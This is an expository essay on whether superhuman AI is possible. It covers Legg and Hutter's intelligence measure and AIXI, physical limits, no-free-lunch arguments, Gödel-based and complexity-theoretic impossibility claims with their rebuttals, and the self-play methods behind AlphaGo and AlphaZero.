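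Today's chips may be much less efficient than that, though some computers already exceed Carlsmith's best guess. He notes that the Fugaku supercomputer performs about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. He also warns against concluding from this that machines will soon be as capable as people, because the right software may be very hard to create.

### A formula for intelligence

More computing power is useful here only if it can make a system more intelligent, so it helps to say exactly what "more intelligent" means. Legg and Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their universal intelligence measure turns this into a formula:

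Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E.

The terms have these meanings:

- π is the agent, a rule that chooses the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, meaning anything that answers the agent's actions with observations and rewards. One example is a game in which the player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins a dollar for each correct guess.
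- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate, with rewards scaled so that they never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.

The weighting favours agents that look for simple explanations. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, even though the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 produces the same four numbers and then 58.

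A narrow system gets a low score on Legg and Hutter's measure, however good it is at its one task. Their example is Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which plays superbly but scores almost nothing outside chess. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward, and usually repeats the best one, would score higher because it can learn a little about almost anything.

### AIXI, the highest possible score

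AIXI is the agent that maximises this measure. Hutter introduced it in 2000, and the report from DeepMind calls it universal AI. It works like this:

1. Treat every computable environment as a hypothesis about the world, with the weight 2^(−K(μ)).
2. After each observation, raise the weight of the hypotheses that predicted it well and lower the weight of the others, following Bayes' rule.
3. For each possible plan, calculate the expected reward, averaged over all the hypotheses by their current weights.
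4. Take the first action of the best plan, see what happens and go back to step 2.

AIXI gets the highest score because it plans with the same weights that the measure uses. It explores when the information seems likely to bring more reward later, and stops once it is certain enough. A specialist can beat it at a particular task, but no agent does better on average across environments.

AIXI can be defined mathematically, which shows that general intelligence can be a coherent idea. Genewein and colleagues also find in it some encouragement about current methods. AIXI is largely a very good predictor, and companies train language models to predict enormous amounts of text. As these models grow, they could in principle approach AIXI's kind of prediction. Genewein and colleagues call such arguments "neither complete nor conclusive". The theory doesn't place people on a scale of intelligence,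 so we can't use it to work out how far below the top we are, or how close to the top a real machine could get.

No computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate K for every environment. Programs can approximate it, but the computing power that brute-force versions need grows very rapidly with each small gain in intelligence. AIXI also can't treat itself as part of the world, because it considers only computable worlds and isn't computable itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by presenting a version of the theory in which an agent can reason about worlds containing itself and others like it.

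A deeper defect is that K depends on the programming language. Changing the language changes K by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates between the two languages, so Legg and Hutter thought the choice was fairly harmless. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the choice can be disastrous.

Suppose the agent's language gives great weight to a world that looks normal as long as the agent does nothing, but withholds all reward for ever if it acts. AIXI will then do nothing as long as it expects some reward from doing nothing. Because it never acts, it never finds out that acting would have been safe. Leike and Hutter showed that one can build such a language around any computable way of behaving. The choice of language can therefore bring any computable agent's score arbitrarily close to the maximum, and the score of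 an AIXI that uses a different language arbitrarily close to the minimum. They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

These languages are contrived, and extra exploration makes the problem less serious. But nobody has found a principled way to decide which language is the natural choice, so the measure can't be used to determine which of two real systems is more intelligent. This is less of a problem for the case that there is room above the human level, because the usual definitions of superintelligence compare machines with people on tasks that people recognise and don't depend on the formula.

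### Limits that bind any intelligence

Several limits apply to every possible mind. Genewein and colleagues list the following, among others:

- **The speed of light.** In one cycle of a three-gigahertz chip, light travels about ten centimetres, so the distant parts of a large machine can't respond to one another within a cycle.
- **Energy and space.** Besides Landauer's minimum, physics limits how fast matter can compute and how much information a finite region with finite energy can hold.
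- **Real time.** Some experiments take as long as they take, and nobody can simulate every organism or economy accurately enough to skip them. Building things takes time too.
- **Ignorance.** No instrument measures with perfect precision, and small errors can ruin long-range predictions.
- **Complexity.** Some problems need so many steps in the worst case that no computer could finish them, though approximate solutions often work well in practice.
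- **Undecidability.** Even a superintelligent program couldn't tell, for every program, whether it will stop.

These limits also apply to people, and none is known to set a maximum just above the human level. Genewein and colleagues point out that it is hard to tell from the list whether a particular feat, such as curing ageing, is out of reach.

In The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, the writer Kevin Kelly stresses that the need for experiments limits progress. He calls the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back "thinkism." He argues that nobody can speed up a cell's metabolism, and that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a particle collider. This is a good objection to the idea that a superintelligence would solve every problem at once, but it doesn't show that superintelligence is impossible. How much experiments slow progress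 depends on the field. In mathematics one can often make progress by thinking alone, and Genewein and colleagues mention that AI has already produced a proof that solutions to a forced version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluids, can break down in finite time.

### Does "smarter than humans" mean anything?

Kelly's main objection is that intelligence is not one quantity. Minds combine many kinds of thinking, including deduction, spatial reasoning and several sorts of memory, and no ranking puts all minds in order. A squirrel can remember where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but that doesn't make squirrels smarter than people. Kelly expects machines to be different from us, with many better than us in some ways but none better at everything.

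He is probably right that no single number captures intelligence, but superintelligence doesn't require one. Suppose a person and a machine are each scored on a list of abilities. Often neither list is better overall, as with the person and the squirrel. But if the machine scores much higher on nearly every ability, it far exceeds the person, and nobody has to add up the scores. Bostrom's definition requires this, since it refers to virtually all fields.

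Kelly also asks why people couldn't already be at the maximum. They may be for some abilities, but it would be odd if a brain so tightly constrained by space, energy and ancestry had reached it in nearly all of them. He compares minds with industrial machines, which as a class are better than human bodies at running, lifting and cutting, although no single machine is better than an average person at everything. This comparison weakens his case, because a superintelligence could be a large collection of systems working together. Kelly concedes at the end that he could be wrong, and puts the chance of "some kind of AI singularity" above zero.

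Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, gives a mathematical version of the objection. He proves that, on his definition, a system is general only relative to a set of tasks, a mix of those tasks, a way of scoring them and a budget of computing power and other resources. He also shows that a tiny change in the mix can stop a system from qualifying as general. This is a fair complaint about loose talk of general intelligence. Anyone who claims that a machine is superintelligent should say which tasks they mean, and "the cognitive work that people do" is still vague. But the claim is meaningful once the tasks are specified, and Majumdar doesn't deny that machines are becoming more capable.

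### No free lunch

In an essay from 2017, since republished on The Intrinsic Perspective, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel goes further and argues that superintelligence is impossible. He draws on the "no free lunch" theorems of David Wolpert and William Macready. Take any two methods of searching for a solution, a₁ and a₂, that never try the same option twice. Let each make m tries, and let d be any sequence of results. Then

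Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂),

where each sum runs over every possible problem f. Over all problems together, no method does better than any other, and whatever a method gains on some problems it loses on the rest.

For example, suppose a program sees the first two digits of a three-digit binary sequence and has to guess the third. There are eight possible sequences. Each opening pair is followed by 0 in one of them and by 1 in another, so any rule for guessing, however clever, gets exactly four of the eight right.

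The no-free-lunch theorem applies only if every possible problem counts equally, and nearly all possible problems are patternless, like a page of random digits. Nobody faces such an even mixture. The world has regularities, and a mind that exploits them will beat one that doesn't. Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence avoids the theorem by giving simple environments more weight.

Hoel accepts that the theorem has this limitation, so he relies instead on a broader principle that improving a mind in one way makes it worse in another. He compares a superintelligence to an organism fitter than every other organism in every environment. It would have to withstand more heat than deep-sea vent bacteria, multiply faster than ordinary bacteria and hunt better than a pack of orcas. He thinks such a creature could be defined but not built. He adds that specialists would outcompete any mind that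 did fairly well at everything.

The best reply is in a reader's comment below the essay. People are better than lizards at a huge variety of problems, despite trade-offs. Trade-offs become unavoidable only for a mind that is already as good as possible, and people may be a long way from that point. The same reader notes that machines can be very fast by human standards even though the speed of light limits them all. Unlike a body, software can also change its trade-offs from one task to the next.

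Hoel's comparison also sets the wrong standard. A superintelligence has to be better than people, not every specialised machine at its own speciality, and it could use those machines as tools. In a later note, Hoel wrote that individual systems had started to do well across multiple tasks and that he now expected human-equivalent general AI in his lifetime, but he still thinks true superintelligence is impossible.

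### Are people already universal?

Deutsch, whose principle about simulating physical systems supports the case for thinking machines, doubts that such machines could be fundamentally smarter than us. In *David Deutsch*, an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he argues that the brain is already a universal computer. It can run any program that doesn't need too much time or memory, so no idea is beyond us in principle. An artificial mind could have more speed and memory, but people could use the same technology to add to their own.

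In practice, speed and memory matter a great deal. A person doing one arithmetic operation a second with pencil and paper would need about 32 million years to match one second of work by a computer running at Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ operations per second. A contributor to *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*, an online discussion, argues that a mind with finite memory can hold only some ideas, so a limit on how much it can hold is also a limit on what it can think.

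Patel objects in the interview that people can't expand their brains easily or without limit. Deutsch's answer depends on technology that would let human thought run as fast as a machine's. Even if such technology is possible, machines could be far ahead of us until someone builds it, and perhaps they would stay far ahead of anyone who chose not to use it.

Patel also asks how universality fits with the large differences between people, given that between 21 and 24 per cent of American adults score at the lowest level on a national literacy survey. Deutsch replies that, apart from brain damage, such differences come from people's knowledge, culture and interests, which he compares to software. Many psychologists would dispute this explanation, but it doesn't help the case against superintelligence. If software alone makes one person a physicist and leaves another unable to add up a bank deposit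 slip, better software could take a machine far beyond both of them. So even if Deutsch is right that people and machines could eventually understand all the same things, machines could still outperform people by a wide margin in almost every field.

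## Has anyone proved that human-level machines are impossible?

A sound proof that no machine can match a person would end the case for superintelligence, even if physics allows intelligence far above the human level. Mathematicians have proved that machines have limits. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, list more than forty results about what programs can decide, predict, explain and so on, though some of them lack rigorous proofs. None of them rules out a machine as capable as a person. But Brcic and Yampolskiy assume that intelligent behaviour is computable, and some of the people who think human-level machines are impossible reject that assumption.

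### The argument from Gödel's theorem

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that formal systems of arithmetic are incomplete. A formal system is a set of axioms with exact rules for deriving theorems from them, so a computer can check its proofs and, given enough time, print all its theorems. For any such system S that includes basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to write a statement G about whole numbers that is true exactly when S has no proof of G. If S proved G, it would also prove that a proof of G exists, because S can check proofs, and that is the opposite of G. So if S is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its opposite, it can't prove G, and so G is true.

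J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that people can see the truth of G although the machine can't prove it, and Penrose developed the argument in books of 1989 and 1994. *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* (2025), an essay against the idea that the mind is a computer, gives a version about statements that every whole number passes some test a computer can carry out. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is a statement of this kind, and so is G. In outline, the argument runs:

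1. Suppose that some machine can prove exactly the statements of this kind that a human mathematician can establish.
2. The machine's theorems form a formal system S, which has its own statement G.
3. If S is consistent, the machine can't prove G.
4. The mathematician sees that S is consistent and concludes that G is true.
5. So the mathematician can establish something that the machine can't, which contradicts the first step. The machine could have been any machine, so no machine matches the mathematician.

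The fourth step is unsound, although the mathematics is sound. Anyone can prove that *if* S is consistent, then G is true, but S can prove that too, as the philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed out in 1960. To do better than the machine, the mathematician has to know that S is consistent. A second theorem of Gödel's shows that S can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.

Mathematicians have good reasons to believe that the usual axioms of arithmetic are consistent. But S is supposed to include everything of this kind that a mathematician could ever establish, and it might be far too long and complicated for anyone to examine in full. Experts have been wrong about much simpler systems. The logician Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from a few axioms, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him that they led to a contradiction.

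The best-known reply to Lucas and Penrose is that people are not known to be consistent. They make mistakes and contradict themselves, even in mathematics. If a machine matches a person, mistakes included, S may well be inconsistent, and then Gödel's theorem doesn't apply to it. *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* therefore assumes an idealised mathematician who never endorses a false statement of the relevant kind. One defence of this assumption is that mathematicians find and correct their errors, so the ideal describes what they would accept after enough thought. But nobody has shown that such correction ends in a consistent set of beliefs, and a machine can match real people without matching an ideal mathematician.

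A computer's statements don't have to be consistent either. Its circuits follow exact rules, but those rules can lead it to guess, state falsehoods and change its answers, as language models do. Turing said in a 1947 lecture that if we expect a machine to be infallible, it can't also be intelligent.

Even if a person's mathematical beliefs are consistent, the person could still be a machine that can't work out its own program, as the philosopher Paul Benacerraf argued in 1967. Without knowing the program, the person couldn't write down its statement G. The impossibility argument also assumes that one fixed machine has to capture all of a person's ability. If the person can add G to what they accept, a machine can do the same, and each then faces a new unprovable statement. Turing had similarly written in 1950 that a person might outdo any given machine but not all of them at once.

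### Can a machine learn to behave like a person?

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make a newer argument in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They grant that the mind is a kind of computation, so some program would behave as people do, but they claim to prove that nobody could find such a program by machine learning in a realistic amount of time. They therefore consider a human-level machine physically possible but not feasible, at least by the methods that AI companies use.

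Their proof is about a fictional engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has much better working conditions than real engineers. Dr Ingenia can collect examples of situations and of what people did in them, with no errors and no bias, and can use any learning method for nothing, including methods that nobody has invented yet. Van Rooij and colleagues call the engineer's task AI-by-Learning. Each situation s is a string of up to n binary digits, and each behaviour is another string. From the examples, the engineer must find a program A, small enough to fit in the available memory, such that

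Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| ÷ |B| + ε(n).

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours, B_s is the set of those a person might show in situation s, and ε(n) is a small margin. The program has to pick a human-like behaviour slightly more often than a random choice would. If 5 out of 100 possible behaviours are human-like, a random choice would succeed 5 per cent of the time, and the program must do better than that.

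The margin may shrink as the situations get longer, but no faster than 1 over some fixed power of n. For example, with a margin of 1/n² and situations of 1,000 digits, the program needs to beat chance by only one in a million. The learning method also needs to succeed only with a probability that isn't negligible in the same sense.

Van Rooij and colleagues argue that even this is intractable, meaning that the resources it needs grow faster than any fixed power of n. For example, on a computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second, a method that takes 2ⁿ steps would finish in about a thousandth of a second when n is 50 but would take about 40,000 years when n is 100.

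The proof uses an artificial problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies examples that each pair a string of digits with a 0 or a 1, and promises that one of two things is true. Either a small, fast program predicts the 0 or 1 perfectly from the string, or no small program predicts it noticeably better than a coin toss. The problem is to say which. Van Rooij and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara that this problem is intractable. Like nearly all such results, Hirahara's proof assumes that some problems whose answers are quick to check are not quick to solve.

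The argument then goes:

1. Suppose that a fast method solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Give it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance in place of examples of human behaviour.
3. Test the program it produces on fresh examples, repeat the whole process many times, and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, answer "perfect". If it doesn't, answer "chance".
5. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible, so no fast method solves AI-by-Learning.

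The fourth step works because, in the chance case, no program small enough to qualify can do well on fresh examples. In the perfect case, a good program exists, so the method should eventually find one that does at least better than chance.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", which may impress people but will be "wrong in exponentially many situations". They draw the same conclusion about single abilities such as language, reasoning and perception. They argue that building the parts separately wouldn't help, because if engineers could then combine them quickly, the whole task would have been tractable all along.

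### Where that proof fails

The problem is in the second step, which replaces the examples of human behaviour with examples from another source. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that van Rooij and colleagues use the same symbol, D, for both sources. When they describe the engineer's task, D is the distribution of human behaviour, meaning how often people do what in which situations, but in the proof it can be any distribution from which a computer can quickly draw examples. A method that learns how people behave may fail completely on the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, in which case there is no contradiction.

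Van Rooij and colleagues have proved that no fast method can learn every pattern that a small, fast program could produce. Guerzhoy notes that computer scientists have known this, at least in broad terms, since the 1980s.

Nothing in the mathematics is specific to people, so one can substitute another task. Guerzhoy's example is ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to test image recognition. If the proof were valid, it would also show that learning to classify these photographs is intractable, but a neural network learned to do it in 2012.

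Van Rooij and colleagues might answer that ImageNet is a single task with pictures of limited size, whereas their theorem is about what happens as situations get more complex. That answer wouldn't work against another of Guerzhoy's examples, learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones. A picture counts as dark if its average brightness is below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. This task stays easy to learn however large the pictures are, but the proof would rule it out too.

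Guerzhoy also compares the mistake with a familiar one about logic puzzles. In one kind of puzzle, you mark each of many statements true or false to satisfy a list of conditions. No known method solves every such puzzle quickly, but the puzzle is easy if each condition mentions only two statements. To show that a particular puzzle is hard, you have to look at that puzzle. Similarly, van Rooij and colleagues would have to show that human behaviour itself is one of the patterns that can't be learned quickly.

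They stress that D is not completely arbitrary, since a program must be able to draw examples from it quickly. Guerzhoy replies that this condition still allows many behaviours that people would never show, such as producing strings of gibberish. Human behaviour is highly structured. A record of people's chess moves, for instance, has to follow the rules of chess.

It would be hard to repair the proof. Someone would first need an exact mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, which nobody has. They would also have to account for the way every learning method favours some patterns over others. Convolutional neural networks, for example, learn easily from photographs because they favour the kinds of patterns found in them. The no-free-lunch theorems imply that no such preference helps with every possible problem, but one might help with behaving like a person. Guerzhoy accepts that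 researchers may never find that preference, but no one has proved that they can't.

Another way to repair the argument would be to find some part of human behaviour that is impossible to learn. People can carry out complicated procedures with pen and paper, including encrypting messages. No machine could learn to predict messages that someone encrypts with a secret random key, but another person couldn't either, and we don't consider that person less intelligent for it.

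Children are a good test of any proof that human-like behaviour can't be learned. They see a limited number of examples of what people do, and within a few years they behave like people. *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* and van Rooij's earlier work set out the tractable cognition thesis, that people can have only the mental abilities a finite brain can exercise in a realistic amount of time. If the thesis covers learning, some physical process does what AI-by-Learning requires.

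Evolution does give children a head start, but pointing this out doesn't defend the proof, which is supposed to cover every learning method, including those with a head start built in. If a method can succeed because it happens to suit human behaviour, then Guerzhoy's objection is right.

Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, adds an argument from evolution. If it were intractable for any physical process to produce beings with human-level language, then either our existence is an almost unimaginably unlikely accident or computer scientists are wrong about which problems are hard. Guerzhoy thinks it is more reasonable to doubt the computer scientists. This argument is weaker against van Rooij and colleagues than the example of children is, because evolution didn't learn from samples of human behaviour. It also doesn't rule out that we are the product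 of enormous luck, a possibility Shulman and Bostrom took seriously.

*Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the proof, published Guerzhoy's reply in 2026. That same year, some of the researchers behind the proof repeated in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* that scaling machine learning up to human-level cognition is intractable. They expect the sun to die out before anyone creates AGI that way, but they don't discuss Guerzhoy's objection. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that the problem is tractable. Learning to behave like a person may still be intractable, and van Rooij and colleagues are right that nobody has proved AGI to be inevitable.

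### Complex systems and the gamble that ruins most players

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, defend a more sweeping conclusion, which they first put forward in a book in 2022. They hold that AGI is mathematically impossible, by any method and on any computer. They don't appeal to a soul or to anything else outside physics. In fact they call themselves strict materialists. Their argument has four steps:

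1. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, namely the human organism in its natural and social surroundings.
2. Mathematics can model a complex system only partially, approximately and for limited purposes.
3. A computer can only run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models.
4. So no computer can reproduce the behaviour that makes people intelligent.

They use "complex" to describe a system whose parts affect one another, and which exchanges energy with its surroundings, evolves, and behaves differently depending on the context. The range of states it can be in can also change. Conversation is one of their main examples, because the speakers keep creating new contexts and changing what they want from each other.

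The formal part of their case is about ergodicity. A process is ergodic if its average over one long history is the same as its average over many parallel histories. Landgrebe and Smith give the example of an idealised bottle of water, at rest and undisturbed. In the long run each molecule is equally likely to be anywhere in the bottle, so you learn the same from following one molecule for long enough as from looking at all of them at once. In a non-ergodic process the two averages can differ.

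They borrow a gamble from Ole Peters to show how. In each round, a fair coin decides whether your wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6. The average result of a round is

½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05,

which looks like a gain of 5 per cent. But a typical player wins about as often as they lose, and one win and one loss together multiply their wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. The typical growth per round is therefore

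√(1.5 × 0.6) = √0.9 ≈ 0.949,

a loss of about 5 per cent.

If everyone starts with $100, the average over all possible outcomes after a hundred rounds is about $13,150, but a player with fifty wins and fifty losses has 52 cents left. A player needs at least 56 wins to come out ahead, so about 86 per cent of players lose money. A few lucky players with huge fortunes account for the high average.

Landgrebe and Smith apply this to machine learning. Training adjusts a system until it makes few errors on past examples. Low training error indicates later performance only if the later cases come from the same distribution as those examples. They argue that human life is non-ergodic and keeps producing situations outside that distribution, so good results in training and testing guarantee nothing about the future.

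But the lack of a guarantee doesn't mean that the system will fail, and some non-ergodic processes are easy to model. The calculation above describes the gamble completely, and a short program could carry it out. Landgrebe and Smith accept this, but say that such a simple example doesn't carry over to real complex systems.

Learning about a non-ergodic process can be easy too. For example, a bag might hold two coins, one that lands heads 90 per cent of the time and one that lands heads 10 per cent of the time. You draw one at random and toss it forever. The average over all possible histories is 50 per cent heads, but the long-run figure in any one history is either 90 or 10 per cent, so the process is non-ergodic. After twenty tosses, a program could still tell almost certainly which coin you had drawn.

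So the mathematics of ergodicity doesn't show that intelligence is beyond computers. The argument depends on its second step, that complex systems are too irregular to model well enough, and Landgrebe and Smith offer no theorem for it. They write, "We do not think that the human mind is capable" of creating mathematics that models complex systems as wholes. They also count all of inanimate nature as complex. Weather is complex, yet computers forecast it usefully several days ahead with partial, approximate models.

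### Three objections to simulating a brain

If a computer could simulate a brain, Landgrebe and Smith would be wrong. They therefore give three objections to the argument that a computer could do so, an argument they trace to the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle.

They first object that the principle is a conjecture. That is true but matters little, because the case for artificial minds requires only that brains be computable. They add that modern physics doesn't support the principle, because physicists have only very incomplete models of nature, most of which apply to artificial or idealised settings. But gaps in physicists' models don't show that brains do anything a computer couldn't.

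The next objection is about the information needed to simulate a brain. To do it from the laws of quantum mechanics, you would need equations for roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, the exact state of each at the start, and a description of the surroundings with which the brain exchanges energy and information. Landgrebe and Smith say that nobody has such a model or could measure the starting conditions. This is a strong objection to copying a brain particle by particle, but the differences between people's brains show that most of that detail can't matter for intelligence. Landgrebe and Smith think the whole system has to function, because even slight disturbances from drugs impair thought. But the fact that certain small changes do harm doesn't show that a simulation has to include everything.

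Finally, they argue that even an exact simulation of a brain would reproduce only one history of a non-ergodic system and could not predict an open environment. But the original brain also follows only one history and can't predict its environment very well. A simulation that coped with the world as well as the person did would be a human-level machine, even if it couldn't predict anything that the person couldn't.

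### Does a builder need a model of the brain?

Landgrebe and Smith treat artificial intelligence as a model of human intelligence in the third step of their argument. But engineers don't have to model how people do something to build a machine that does it. Aeroplanes fly without flapping, and calculators multiply without imitating mental arithmetic. This holds even when nobody understands the human method. Linguists have no complete set of rules for English, but language models write mostly correct English because training produced a method that works.

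Landgrebe and Smith admit that language models handle syntax well and count them as partial models of a complex system. That leaves open how much partial models can do, which we can find out only by building them. In an earlier essay, *Intelligence. And what computers still can't do*, they object that language models "merely compute the most likely symbol output sequence". But knowing that a system predicts likely symbols doesn't tell us how good its output can be. If the text so far is most of a proof, continuing it well may require working out the next step.

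Human learning is also a problem for Landgrebe and Smith's view. They say that the brain can respond suitably to non-ergodic processes with no preparation at all, and they define intelligence as this ability. But a brain is a physical system that has learned from a limited past, its own and its ancestors'. If the future differs too much from the past for a machine to learn anything reliable, it should differ too much for a child as well. Children do learn, so there may be enough regularity for a machine to learn too.

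They could reply that the brain does something other than run a mathematical model. As materialists, though, they would then face Chalmers's answer to Penrose, that engineers could build a device that uses the same physical process. They also argue that engineers can't train a machine to be intelligent, because much of human intelligence is practical and unconscious, so nobody could ever supply the training data. But a robot that learns by acting can collect its own data, much as a child does.

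Landgrebe and Smith do make one testable prediction. They expect tests on new material, which developers can't train for, to show that machines fail on sequences of symbols absent from their training. They already see signs of this in tests of "reasoning models", language models that work through a problem at length before answering. But AI has produced new mathematics that its training material couldn't have contained, including the proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations.

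### What if the machine doesn't think like a person?

A superintelligence need not resemble a person, so a proof that machines can't reproduce the human mind might not rule one out. Even if Lucas were right about Gödel's theorem, a computer that couldn't recognise the truth of its own statement G could still outdo every engineer, doctor and mathematician at the problems they work on. It could therefore still meet Bostrom's definition, which requires superiority in virtually all fields. Penrose's wider claim about quantum processes in the brain would be a stronger objection to superintelligent computers, but it goes well beyond the theorem and doesn't rule out other kinds of machine. Guerzhoy notes that Penrose allows human thought to be some kind of computation, though not the kind that Turing machines perform.

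Van Rooij and colleagues require a machine to behave like a person, so a program that made a brilliant move no person would make would fail their test. Their mathematics covers any pattern, so one could also use it to argue that machines can't learn correct answers, but the reply about arbitrary distributions would apply again. The theorem also covers only learning from examples, so it doesn't limit a machine that improves by trying things out, or that searches for an answer and checks it. Complexity theory shows that some problems are hard for everyone, but *10 quick takes about AGI*, an online post, points out that the field's results mostly describe how fully general, exact methods behave as problems grow without limit. A superhuman machine only has to find better approximate answers than people do to problems of the size people face.

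Landgrebe and Smith's argument is different because it would apply to a machine of any design. If they were right that no computer can cope with an open and changing world, no computer could negotiate a treaty or run a company better than people do, however little it resembled a human mind. That would rule out superintelligence in computers, though not machines far better than people at mathematics or Go, where the rules stay fixed. But this argument also has the least proof, and the best evidence that a physical system can cope with an open and changing world is that people do it every day.

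## What do superhuman game players and sorting machines show?

None of the claimed proofs of impossibility rules out a machine that surpasses people at one task with fixed rules. Such machines have existed for decades, and people who think superintelligence is achievable often cite them as evidence. Games are the clearest case, because the result leaves little room to argue about who played better.

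### Deep Blue and search

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. It played by looking ahead. From the position on the board it generated the legal moves, the replies to each move, the replies to those, and so on to a certain depth. It then gave each position at the end of a line a score:

v = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_nφ_n

Each φ is a feature of the position, such as the balance of pieces or the safety of the king, and each w is a weight for how much that feature matters. The program works backwards from these scores, taking the highest at its own turns and the lowest at its opponent's.

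A shortcut called alpha-beta pruning lets a chess program skip most of the positions it would otherwise have to examine. Suppose the program has found a move that keeps the game level. It then examines a second move and finds a reply that wins the program's queen. It can ignore the other replies to the second move, because that move is worse than the first. With this shortcut and special chips, Deep Blue examined more than 100 million positions a second.

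Strong human players helped choose Deep Blue's features, so much of the chess knowledge behind its calculations came from people. But none of its programmers could have beaten Kasparov. They knew how to make a machine search, and that was enough for it to find moves they would never have found themselves. This largely answers the popular version of Lovelace's objection, that a program can't be better at something than the people who wrote it.

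### AlphaGo and human examples

The same approach didn't work in Go. A typical position has far more legal moves than one in chess, and nobody could write a good scoring formula. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes the game as so subtle that no scientist found rules of thumb that worked, so programs had to learn to judge positions from examples.

DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in records of human games, then improved by playing against versions of itself. During a game, it combined what it had learned with a search of possible moves. In 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the history of Go, by four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game surprised Lee and the commentators, and players still discuss it. Lee had assumed that AlphaGo was just a machine calculating probabilities, but *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) recounts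 that he changed his mind after seeing the move and said, "Surely AlphaGo is creative."

A system can become better than the people whose examples it learned from, as AlphaGo did. But besides imitating those people, AlphaGo used self-play and search to find out which moves won games, whether or not anyone had played them before. Its record is therefore weak evidence of how far a system could get by imitation alone.

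### How AlphaZero taught itself

DeepMind's next version, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games at all. AlphaZero then extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a loop that begins with a neural network whose weights are random and which therefore plays at random:

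1. **The network proposes.** It takes a position s and gives two outputs, (p, v) = f(s). The first, p, is a list of probabilities, one for each legal move. The second, v, is an estimate of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.
2. **The search improves the proposal.** The program explores many continuations. At each step it favours moves that the network thinks likely, that have led to good positions so far and that it hasn't yet tried often. The share of the search that each move receives gives a new list of probabilities, π.
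3. **The program plays.** It picks moves for both sides from π until the game ends, and the rules determine the result z, which is −1, 0 or +1.
4. **The network learns.** Training adjusts its weights to reduce the error

   l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

   and the loop starts again with the adjusted network.

The first part of the error shrinks as the network predicts the winner more accurately, and the second shrinks as its initial guesses get closer to the search's results. In the third part, θ stands for all the weights, and c is a small number that discourages very large weights.

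For example, suppose the network gives a quiet move a probability of 60 per cent and a knight sacrifice 10 per cent. The search finds that the quiet move loses a pawn and the sacrifice leads to a strong attack, so it devotes 70 per cent of its effort to the sacrifice. Training then moves the network's probability for the sacrifice from 10 towards 70 per cent. If the network valued the position at 0.2 and the player goes on to win, the first part of the error is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, and training also raises the network's estimate of the position's value.

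The loop works because looking ahead usually improves on a first guess. The network learns to guess immediately what previously took a search to find. The next search then starts from better guesses and reaches better conclusions, which the network learns in turn. No person has to know what good play looks like, because all the information comes from the rules, which determine what moves are legal and who has won.

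AlphaZero trained for about nine hours and overtook Stockfish, then the strongest conventional chess program, after four. It was this fast because DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate games. One such chip would have needed about five years. AlphaZero also needed far more practice than any grandmaster. It learned from millions of games, whereas a person who played ten games a day for sixty years would play about 220,000.

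### The matches and the Elo scale

DeepMind first tested AlphaZero against Stockfish in 100 games. ChessBase's *the future is here alphazero learns chess* reported that AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. The conditions didn't suit Stockfish particularly well, because it had only a gigabyte of memory for storing positions and exactly one minute for every move, so it couldn't save time on easy moves to spend on hard ones.

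The rematch was fairer. Stockfish ran on the hardware used in the computer chess championship, and each side had three hours a game plus 15 seconds a move. Over 1,000 games, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. A library of prepared openings helped Stockfish. According to *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match*, the version with the library won a substantial number of games when AlphaZero played Black, but still lost the match.

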